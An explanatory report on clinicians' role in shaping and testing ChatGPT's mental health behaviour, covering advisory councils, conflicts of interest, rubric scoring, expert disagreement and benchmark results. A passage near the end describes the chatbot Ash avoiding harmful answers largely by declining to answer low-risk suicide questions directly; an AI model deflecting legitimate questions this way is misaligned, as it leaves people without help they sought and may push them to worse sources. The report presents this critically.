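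Even a balanced panel can give lopsided advice if the company asks it a narrow set of questions, such as OpenAI's early ones about parental controls. A member who thought the main problem was how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations could say so, but only by raising a topic the company hadn't asked about.

ICT&health reported that the council's first meeting dealt mainly with the positive possibilities of AI for mental well-being, but OpenAI says only that "some" of the initial discussions concerned what well-being is and how ChatGPT might empower people. A positive first meeting would prove little anyway, since the council could discuss harms at the next one. A year's agendas would be much better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

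Neugnot-Cerioli describes a project of her own that began with the companies' questions. Product teams wanted to know how human a chatbot's persona should be, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, whether to limit time, and how to handle a teenager who mentions suicide. She started there because the teams were already making these decisions and could act on the answers. This approach may leave out larger questions, although the conversations with the companies already pointed to the question of where legitimate support ends and undue emotional influence begins. The outside experts then broadened the meaning of well-being beyond clinical outcomes to include a teenager's capacity to develop judgement, find a place among peers and tolerate frustration. With that broader view, she came to treat time limits, reminders and crisis responses as connected settings that either keep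 a chatbot in the role of a tool or let it start to replace relationships.

So good advisors can broaden a question, at least when the format gives them enough time. Her project included long consultations and a two-day workshop, which is more time than a regular check-in is likely to allow. Even so, the product teams' list didn't include the Jed Foundation's question of whether minors should have such chatbots at all.

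Social media research shows a similar pattern in which topics get studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their 295 articles into five topics. Authors with industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, where many experiments test users' reactions to false headlines, but scarce in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this pattern if firms preferred to support research on users' choices over research on their own products, although the data can't show that the firms' support caused it. In mental health, the topic closest to the council's work, the share of industry-tied articles was about average, so the study gives no sign of the same bias there.

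### Do industry ties go with favourable conclusions?

Medicine has studied this question longer than the technology industry has. Its closest equivalent to an expert council is the panel that writes a clinical practice guideline, which recommends treatments to doctors. Many panel members have worked for the companies whose drugs they assess. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, reviewed twelve studies, nine of them from the United States, and found that most guidelines had authors with industry ties.

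*Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* covers 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies. Of their 254 authors, 135 (53%) had a conflict of interest. The most common kind, found in 83 of the 135, was work as a consultant, advisory board member or employee. Only one of the 45 guidelines included a statement about conflicts, so a reader who relied on the guidelines alone would have missed almost all of the conflicts.

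Rules against conflicts of interest don't reliably prevent them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compares organisations' stated policies with the guidelines they issued. Of the 41 organisations that required most members of a panel to be free of conflicts, 25 published a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies.

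It is less certain whether these ties change the recommendations. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review that compared guidelines with and without conflicts of interest. Those with conflicts were 26% more likely to make a favourable recommendation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely, so the data are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a small decrease. The evidence is firmer for individual studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, summarising earlier work on industries such as tobacco, food and drugs, write that research with industry links consistently favours the results the industry prefers.

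They add that this can happen without anyone falsifying anything. A firm can support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce findings it likes, and the published record will tilt in its favor even if each scientist would have written the same papers without the money. A company could shape a council in the same way, by inviting people whose sincere opinions it already likes.

For social media, their study measures ties and topics but doesn't test whether tied authors reached friendlier conclusions. Its disclosure figures may be the most useful for judging a panel. About half of the articles (49%) had at least one author with a recent tie that the journal's rules would cover, but only 20% gave any sign of a link to industry. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. These figures are probably too low, because public records rarely show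 consulting or board seats, and advisory work could easily go unrecorded in the same way.

Medical guideline panels write for doctors, and an author with ties to a company may be tempted to mislead those doctors in the company's favour. A chatbot company's council primarily advises the company itself, which has some interest in hearing bad news early, since flattering advice does it no good if the product then hurts someone. The comparison with medicine fits better once the company cites its council in public, because it is then asking parents and regulators to trust the council's judgement.

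### The case for advisors who know the industry

Some of what looks like bias in the choice of advisors is a preference for relevant knowledge. Someone who advises on a chatbot needs to know roughly how it works, what the company can change and how people use it. De Choudhury has spent years studying how people in distress use online technology, which is a reason to include her. An expert who refuses on principle to deal with chatbot companies may also give poor advice on the details of a crisis message. These are good reasons to have some members like De Choudhury, but they don't justify drawing nearly all the members from technology research. The company's engineers already understand the technology and could explain it to a suicide specialist in an afternoon.

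A company facing a wrongful-death lawsuit also has reasons to want advisors with independent reputations, because a panel of its known friends would impress neither a judge nor a journalist. The missing specialist doesn't fit the argument of OpenAI's critics well. If the company had only wanted to deflect criticism, it would surely have included one and avoided an embarrassing headline. Habit and a search among familiar fields explain the omission at least as well as a wish to avoid criticism.

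A company gains public credibility mostly from the names of the advisors it announces. A respected researcher with moderate views adds as much credibility as one who wants the product withdrawn, and is much easier to work with. Companies therefore have a real incentive to appoint credible people, but only a weak incentive to choose their strongest critics.

The most practical argument for putting critics on the council concerns access to data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists who study social media depend on the platforms for data, for experiments and even for basic facts about how the products work. Chatbots present a similar problem, since only OpenAI can count how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning or check how often its software misses those signs. Outside critics can say anything but have to guess at much of it. A critic on the council could ask for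 the numbers and might use them better than anyone, but OpenAI's description of the council doesn't mention any right to see data.

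## How does clinicians' feedback enter a chatbot's training and testing?

A clinician's rating or example of an ideal reply affects a chatbot only after the company's engineers turn it into training data or part of a test.

### OpenAI's five steps

In October 2025 OpenAI described a five-step process in which staff define a harm, measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or the product, and measure again. One of the company's examples is a user who tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people.

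Staff first have to decide whether a remark like that is a problem. Many people enjoy ChatGPT and also have friends, so OpenAI's taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, well-being or duties. The company also chooses which harms to define. It began its new work on severe symptoms with psychosis and mania, which it considers relatively common and very intense emergencies. It wrote that clinicians had "validated" this focus, which suggests that they confirmed a choice staff had already made.

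To measure the harm, staff use test conversations, data from real ones and user research. Software has to find the relevant conversations among a huge number of ordinary ones. Making it more sensitive catches more people in trouble but also flags more people who are fine. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Clinicians know this trade-off from screening for rare diseases and could advise on it, but the company sets the balance. OpenAI fills its evaluations with conversations likely to draw out bad answers, so the failure rates don't represent everyday use.

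Outside experts then review the definitions. A psychologist might point out that a widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening isn't necessarily neglecting anyone. A single clinician can probably change the most at this stage, because OpenAI uses the taxonomy both to train the model and to score it. If nobody catches a mistake in a definition, the model is trained on that mistake and the tests count the resulting behavior as correct.

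In the fourth step, OpenAI trains the model and adjusts the product around it, for example by adding access to hotlines. Clinicians' ideal replies and analyses are most useful at this step. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers AI to people is friendly, but explains that ChatGPT is meant to add to what other people give, not to replace them. Developers commonly use such material either to train the model to imitate ideal replies or, when it includes ratings, to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. They then use the reward model to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

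OpenAI hasn't explained which method it used to train on the clinicians' work, or how much weight it gave that work relative to the rest of the training data. A small amount could still have a large effect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task.

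In the last step, OpenAI tested the new model in two ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the new model gave fewer undesired answers than an older one. Software also scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance. The software measured compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomies, so its scores couldn't reveal a mistake in them. The clinicians' review could, but only if they used their own judgement instead of simply marking answers against the taxonomies, and it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether they did.

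OpenAI released the update on 3 October and published baseline safety results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. These tests could have a more lasting effect than any one update, since staff will now see a score on these subjects for each new model. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't specify a score that would stop a release.

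Clinicians also gave what OpenAI calls high-level guidance on its approach. This guidance could affect any of the five steps, and it is the hardest contribution to trace because it produces no answers or ratings.

### How a clinical opinion becomes a score

By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers for OpenAI. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so this was equivalent to less than a tenth of one percent of one week's messages. The company also changes its models often, and each new version answers differently. Physicians can't repeat their reviews for every version, so their feedback has to become rules that software can apply.

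The usual form is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In an invented case, a father writes that his 15-year-old daughter has cut her arm and begged him not to tell anyone. A psychiatrist might write this rubric for the chatbot's reply:

| Criterion (invented example) | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks whether she is in danger now | +10 |
| Explains how to reach urgent help | +6 |
| Acknowledges the father's fear | +4 |
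| Dismisses the cutting as attention-seeking | −8 |

A language model then checks each reply against the criteria and adds up the points. A reply that asks about danger and acknowledges the father's fear, but leaves out urgent help, gets 14 of the 20 available points, or 70%. A reply that does all three but also calls the cutting attention-seeking gets 12 points, or 60%.

If the psychiatrist had set the penalty at 5 points, the second reply would have scored 75% and won. The size of the penalty is therefore a clinical judgement about how much harm the dismissive remark does, and the software applies it automatically to every reply.

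OpenAI made this method widely known with HealthBench. It worked with 262 physicians on the test's 5,000 conversations, each of which has its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model did the scoring. The Decoder's article reports that the model's judgements matched doctors' about as often as doctors' matched each other's.

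It is sensible to expect scoring software to agree with doctors as closely as they agree with each other, but this standard is easy to meet where doctors often disagree. The software may also agree with one doctor more than another. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people and a language model rated an AI counsellor. The two people gave exactly the same score 74.2% of the time, while the model matched one of them 78.7% of the time and the other 90.3%. Using the model in place of both people would therefore have mostly reproduced the second person's ratings.

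*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) lists Anthropic and Meta among the developers that report HealthBench results in their technical documents, so physicians whom OpenAI recruited now help define a good answer for its competitors too. But HealthBench covers all of medicine, and a single overall score can hide how a model handles mental health. With clinicians' help, the researchers picked out the 610 mental health conversations, about 12% of the total, and used them to compare 20 models. The best models were statistically tied, so this part of HealthBench can no longer rank them.

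*HealthBench-Psych* used three language models from different companies as scorers and reports that all three ranked the 20 tested models almost identically. This eases the concern that a company's scoring model favours its own products. However, all three applied the same physician-written criteria, so a poor criterion would have skewed all three sets of scores in the same way.

The 700,000 reviews also cover all of medicine. If the same 12% of them concerned mental health, that would be about 85,000 answers. This is a rough guess, as OpenAI hasn't published the real figure.

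### MentalHealthBench

When OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026, it argued that most existing evaluations focus on emergencies and score answers against broad criteria fixed in advance. They show little about how a chatbot handles a difficult relationship, everyday stress or a worried relative, where its advice can also be harmful.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news item, gives more detail on the test's design. The test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, ranging from everyday concerns to high-risk situations and emergencies. The conversations include four types of user, among them teenagers, adults and carers. More than 80 clinicians from 22 countries helped to build the test, and the scoring uses 5,262 weighted criteria.

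That is about four criteria per conversation, less than half as many as in HealthBench. A shorter rubric isn't necessarily worse, because a few well-chosen criteria may cover what a clinician cares about. The 80 experts come from 22 countries, an average of fewer than four per country, so one psychologist's view of when to involve a teenager's parents could represent a whole country.

Synthetic conversations protect users' privacy because no real person's crisis ends up in a public file. But their realism depends on how well their makers imagine people in distress, who may be vaguer or more contradictory than an invented user. MentalHealthBench is open, which gives it a clear advantage over the internal evaluations OpenAI described in October 2025. A psychiatrist who has never worked for OpenAI can examine the test and object to it.

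### What does 71–77% agreement mean?

All of these methods rely on clinicians being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and on their broadly agreeing. OpenAI tested agreement by having experts judge whether the same answers were desirable or undesirable. The experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI described their reliability as "fair".

Three verdicts in four may sound like decent agreement, but two people who judge at random will also agree fairly often. If each of them approves half of the answers by flipping a coin, they will agree on about half. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

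kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With 75% observed agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or 0.50.

Chance agreement rises when the experts approve most answers. If each approves 80%, they will both approve 64% by chance (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. The same 75% agreement then gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

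| Share of answers each expert approves | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 75% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Suppose two psychiatrists judge 200 chatbot answers and agree on 150. If each rejects 100, they reject 75 of the same ones, so when one finds an answer unacceptable, the other usually does too. If each rejects only 40, they reject just 15 of the same ones, and the second psychiatrist accepts 25 of the 40 answers that the first rejected. A company that asked only one of them would then get a quite different list of bad answers depending on whom it asked.

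OpenAI's October post included neither a kappa nor the share of answers that the experts approved. The word "fair" gives only a rough idea of the kappa, because researchers use it for different ranges. On a common scale for kappa, it means 0.21 to 0.40, which would be consistent with experts approving roughly 70% to 80% of the answers. On the scale that Jafari and colleagues use for a related statistic, it means 0.40 to 0.59. OpenAI had picked difficult conversations, in which bad answers were presumably more common than in everyday use, so the worst figures in the table are somewhat less likely.

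Raw agreement between physicians would mean almost nothing for some of OpenAI's other tests. Digital Watch reported that before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians rated 99.6% of the answers they tested as safe and accurate. Two physicians who each approved 99.6% of answers at random would agree more than 99% of the time.

Kappa and similar statistics can also understate agreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated how well chatbots recognised a user's growing delusions from day to day. Four of the chatbots never got past the lowest stage, and the raters agreed more about these than about any others. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was still negative for these four, because the ratings varied so little that a few disagreements were enough to push it below zero. OpenAI would therefore do best to publish the raw agreement,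 the kappa and the share of approved answers together.

### Psychiatrists who rated the same answers

Jafari and colleagues studied disagreement among experts much more closely. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the scoring guide together for 90 minutes, then each rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written them.

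The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same reply nearly the same score and close to 0 when scores depend mostly on the rater. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. For all the ratings together it was 0.27, which means that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the replies.

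The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where their scores were typically about 0.6 points from their average on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every topic, so the paper puts a little too much emphasis on disagreement in the most dangerous cases.

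The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledges the chatbot's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that another gave a 4. Both understood the scoring guide but wanted different things from a chatbot. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

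A developer couldn't correct the strict psychiatrist's boundary ratings by adjusting for harshness, because nearly every reply got a 2, which gives almost no information about which replies are better. An adjustment would have worked if this psychiatrist had simply been harsher than the others throughout. The psychiatrist had in effect answered a policy question, whether a chatbot should always say what it is, and a company could settle that directly without collecting 360 ratings.

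The study's figures are a poor estimate for OpenAI's network because it had only three raters, all trained in the United States, who saw single replies without the rest of the conversation. The harm scores are also hard to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every quality but later treat high harm scores as a sign of more harm. The strict psychiatrist's very high harm scores could therefore mean great concern or hardly any. The findings on boundaries don't depend on how the harm scores are read.

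Other raters have agreed more closely on more concrete questions. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the four raters reached an alpha of 0.76 when they judged which stage of recognition a chatbot had reached, but only 0.49 when they judged its interpretation of what the user described. The two raters of the counsellor in *PsychAgent* had a kappa of 0.68, although their 74.2% exact agreement falls within OpenAI's range. They had more than two scores to choose from, which makes an exact match harder, and their version of kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a minor difference. Neither paper directly tested psychiatrists, but the results suggest that the wording of a question greatly affects agreement.

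A good argument for rubrics is that two psychiatrists who can't agree on a score for boundaries will probably agree on whether a reply contains the words "I'm an AI". But they still have to decide whether the rubric should reward those words, and by how many points. Once somebody decides, the software will apply the rule consistently, and the scores will no longer show that the experts disagreed.

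### What happens to minority opinions

When experts disagree, developers usually average their ratings, which works well for careless mistakes because they tend to cancel out. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of ten similar psychiatrists would raise it to about 0.79, which counts as excellent. A company with a large network of clinicians can therefore get a very stable average even when they disagree.

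The average may still be a rating that none of them would defend. On boundaries, the lenient psychiatrist's 4 and the strict one's 2 average to a 3, and a model trained on that score learns that the reply was mediocre. The lenient psychiatrist thought it was good, and the strict one would have asked for one more sentence. The model learns neither opinion from the average, nor which sentence was missing.

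The loss of information can be more serious when experts disagree about danger. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. They disagreed 229 times, and the most common split, 27.5% of the disagreements, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Treating such a split as a middling rating would hide the warning of harm. Language models then matched the clinicians' consensus closely, with agreement coefficients of 0.77 to 0.82, but a consensus score omits the disagreements behind it.

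Suppose ten clinicians rate a reply that encourages a 16-year-old to talk to her parents tonight. Nine approve. The tenth, who works with abused children, objects because the girl has said she is afraid to go home. The reply gets 90% approval, and the model learns to give more replies like it. Recruiting another 90 clinicians wouldn't help if specialists in abuse remained one in ten. The tenth clinician might be wrong, and the majority right. The company can find out only by reading the objection, so a clinician's written analysis is much more useful here than a score.

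When experts disagree, some researchers ask another expert to decide, a process called adjudication. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists judged whether clinical notes contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third reviewed every case they disagreed on. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI used several rounds of physician adjudication for HealthBench Professional, its test of chatbots on clinicians' own work.

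Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can work for chatbot answers, because it assumes that a correct answer exists and that discussion will reveal it. One of their psychiatrists said there is "no blood test for a good response". They also worry that experts who discuss cases for long enough will start to conform. These objections are strong if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists think, but weaker for a company that has to ship a product, because ChatGPT must send the user some reply, and any reply will follow somebody's standard. Adjudication at least produces a decision that a clinician has read and is prepared to defend, while averaging experts' judgments does not.

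Jafari and colleagues would rather keep the disagreement in the data. Each expert would state their clinical approach before rating, and the company would store the ratings by approach and disclose which approaches it had used. Stanford AI Lab has built a related dataset, MENTAT, in which clinicians annotated psychiatric decisions, including deliberately ambiguous ones. OpenAI wrote that it measures agreement to understand where professional opinions differ and how to align the model with sound clinical judgement. It didn't explain how it decides which judgement is sound when clinicians disagree.

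Jafari and colleagues also suggest that when disagreement is strong, a chatbot should be more conservative or a human reviewer should step in. That seems right for the girl who is afraid to go home. But caution has risks too. One of the three psychiatrists they interviewed worried about replies that are perfectly safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and doesn't try again.

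## Did the clinicians' work make chatbot answers safer?

ChatGPT's answers to people in distress improved after OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October 2025, at least on the tests OpenAI published. More than 170 clinicians had worked on the update. The update is the best-measured case of its kind, but none of the measurements separates the clinicians' contribution from OpenAI's other changes at the time.

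### The October 2025 results

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. The clinicians compared the new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, while the scoring software compared it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT's answers fell short of the company's standards in real use before and after the update.

| Area | Clinicians: undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Software: answers that met OpenAI's standard, August to October | Real use: estimated failures, compared with August |
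|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% fewer (677 answers) | 27% to 92% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 answers) | 77% to 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 answers) | 50% to 97% | About 80% fewer |

Converting the software's scores to failure rates makes them easier to compare with the other columns. On psychosis and mania, the August model failed 73% of the time and the new one failed 8% of the time, a drop of roughly 90%. So the same update cut failures by 39%, 65% or about 90%, depending on the measurement.

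These figures should not be combined, because the clinicians and the software probably judged different conversations by different standards. If the new model failed 8% of the time, and that was 39% less often than GPT-4o, then GPT-4o must have failed about 13% of the time. The August GPT-5 failed 73% of the time, so it would have failed more than five times as often as the older GPT-4o, which is hard to believe.

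The Decoder's article *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the jump from 27% to 92% without mentioning the August baseline, then gave the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o three sentences later. A reader would naturally assume that both figures measured progress since GPT-4o.

The clinicians' figures also don't show how often the new model gives undesired answers, because OpenAI published only the percentage drop. A 39% drop could mean a fall from 60 undesired answers in every 100 to 37, or from 10 to 6. In the first case, the new model would still give undesired answers to more than a third of the difficult messages.

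### Hard tests and a changing yardstick

OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns already contain bad answers from past models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Using these cases makes the tests useful to engineers, who learn little from a test that every model passes, but it also exaggerates progress.

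Suppose an old model and a new one each fail one difficult conversation in ten, but not always the same ones. If a company tests the new model on 1,000 conversations that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, even though they are equally safe.

This can't explain the whole October result. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released after it had built the tests, should have had the same advantage, but in the November round of tests it scored only 68% on mental health, while the updated October model scored 94%. OpenAI evidently changed the October model in a way that made it much better at mental health conversations.

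The tests also changed between October and November. The same August model scored 51% on emotional reliance in October and 69% in November. In October, OpenAI reported that the update had raised the score on a self-harm test covering users' intent from 87% to 93%. In November, the versions from before and after the update both scored 89% on the test of that name. OpenAI had warned that its two new tests, on mental health and emotional reliance, might change, but the self-harm test was an older one.

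GPT-5.1 Instant, which replaced the October model as the faster version of ChatGPT in November, lost some of the gains. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. OpenAI called both changes slight. Its early data from real use pointed to a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, but both results were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Even so, staff had seen the higher failure rates in the new tests before OpenAI released the model. GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better than the August version on both tests.

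### What else changed at the same time

Besides retraining the model in this period, OpenAI gave users easier access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. The routing alone could account for some of the drop in inadequate answers in real use. OpenAI credits its 65% reduction in such answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", without separating their effects.

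This affects the automated scores and the clinicians' ratings less, since they concern the models' answers and not the hotline buttons around them. But GPT-5 was a new generation of model, so some of its advantage over GPT-4o may have nothing to do with mental health training. Comparing the October version with the August one avoids most of this problem, though engineers may have made other changes in those seven weeks.

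A general improvement in the model probably explains some of the fall in self-harm failures in the October scores, because a subject that the clinicians apparently had no part in improved even more. Failures on requests for self-harm instructions, which the clinicians worked on, fell from 19.5% to 11%, a drop of 44%. Failures on one category of sexual content, which was apparently outside their work, fell from 21.5% to 9%, a drop of 58%.

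Failures fell by about 90% on mental health and about 95% on emotional reliance, far more than on any other subject in the table. This is the best evidence that work aimed at these subjects was effective. It doesn't show how much of the drop was due to clinicians, because OpenAI's staff wrote the taxonomies, chose the training method and produced an unknown share of the training material.

### How OpenAI could isolate the clinicians' part

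OpenAI could settle this by training three copies of the August model. The first would use only the company's taxonomies. The second would also get a few thousand ideal replies and ratings from staff without clinical training, and the third would get the same number from clinicians. Without the second copy, any improvement in the third could be due to the extra examples of people in distress rather than the clinicians' expertise.

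All three copies would then answer the same conversations, with routing switched off. Clinicians who had taken no part in the training would rate the answers without knowing which copy had produced them. About 900 conversations would usually be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 8% from one of 12%, and OpenAI already has more than 1,000 for each subject. If the clinician-trained copy did no better than the staff-trained one, OpenAI would know it had been paying for expertise it didn't need for this purpose. The clinicians might still have improved the taxonomies, which all three copies share. To test that, OpenAI would need a separate trial with a taxonomy that no clinician had reviewed.

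Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each one. Software then labelled the new answers. Both models answered the same conversations, so a difference between them can't be due to one having easier users. But the models were built differently in many ways, so the comparison can't show whether the clinicians' work improved the answers.

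### How later models did in outside tests

Outside researchers found some of the same improvement soon after the update. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. This fits Transluce's finding that newer models do better when the crisis is obvious. But the nonprofit, which advises families on technology and worked with psychiatrists at Stanford, still rated all four unacceptable for teenagers' mental health support because they kept missing other conditions.

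*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on 2,160 invented crises. GPT-5's answers improved the situation 86.7% of the time on average, and 91.9% when the subject was suicide. The average for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 43.8%. The two models differ in so many ways that these results can't show whether their clinicians' work caused the large gap.

The least favorable results for OpenAI come from *Beyond Simulations* (2026), in which Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues reran a published set of risky prompts on three generations of GPT-5 and on Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support.

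| Harmful answers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% | 8.4% |
| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% | 9.9% |

On this test, the two later models did clearly worse than the first GPT-5, but in OpenAI's own self-harm tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than its predecessor. Both results could be right. The prompts were different, and the researchers reached the models through OpenAI's interface for software developers, without ChatGPT's filters and routing, so a ChatGPT user might never have seen some of those answers.

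Most of the paper's researchers, including its lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had a reason to choose tests that favored it. They did report results for two other sets of prompts, which contained plainly unsafe requests and attempts to talk the model into giving suicide methods over several turns. Every model scored close to 100% on those sets, and the differences between models appeared in less obvious cases.

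Ash also avoids harmful answers partly by not answering. On questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very low risk, the GPT-5 models answered directly every time, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Someone whose reasonable question is deflected may turn to a worse source. A chatbot that says nothing useful can still get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful content, which makes the 0.4% a little less impressive.

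A claim of clinical oversight isn't a reliable sign that a product is safe, either. In Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists held more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. Such apps often advertise oversight by clinicians, but the ones tested were frequently no safer than general chatbots. Clinicians may have had little influence over these apps, or they may have had a lot, but the underlying models were weaker.

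People outside the companies can also write safety criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested four leading models on 16 messages written as if by people with delusions or hallucinations, based on case descriptions from the clinical literature. Mental health professionals with experience of psychosis helped to write the criteria, and human raters agreed almost perfectly on how to apply them. The experts who rated answers for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Sixteen messages are too few to certify a chatbot, but criteria this clear could be used on a much larger set.

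For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing which model was in each one. The scoring form records the first thing in each conversation that led to a poor rating, so developers can see what to fix. These raters also worked for a company with an interest in the field, the mental health provider Spring Health.

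### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had just finished testing teenagers' accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after.

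Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then checked what ChatGPT offered to a 13-year-old.

| ChatGPT's answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
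| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is correct. But it had missed 23% before the launch, so the overall change was about six prompts out of 201. The share of answers that named a hotline fell more substantially, from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

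A fall from 63% to 3% looks more like a deliberate change than an accident. OpenAI may have decided that a depressed teenager should hear about a parent or a doctor instead of a hotline, and some clinicians would agree. The institute also criticises ChatGPT for giving crisis resources in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need any. But this reasoning doesn't justify leaving resources out of answers about suicide and self-harm, and one in eight of those contained no resource of any kind, both before and after.

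The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the content was sound, and better in places than before the launch. ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie count, and recognised that a fluttering heartbeat after purging was dangerous. But it asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, virtually every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. In response to a prompt about a friend's goodbye message with a picture of a cut, ChatGPT gave advice but didn't ask where the friend was.

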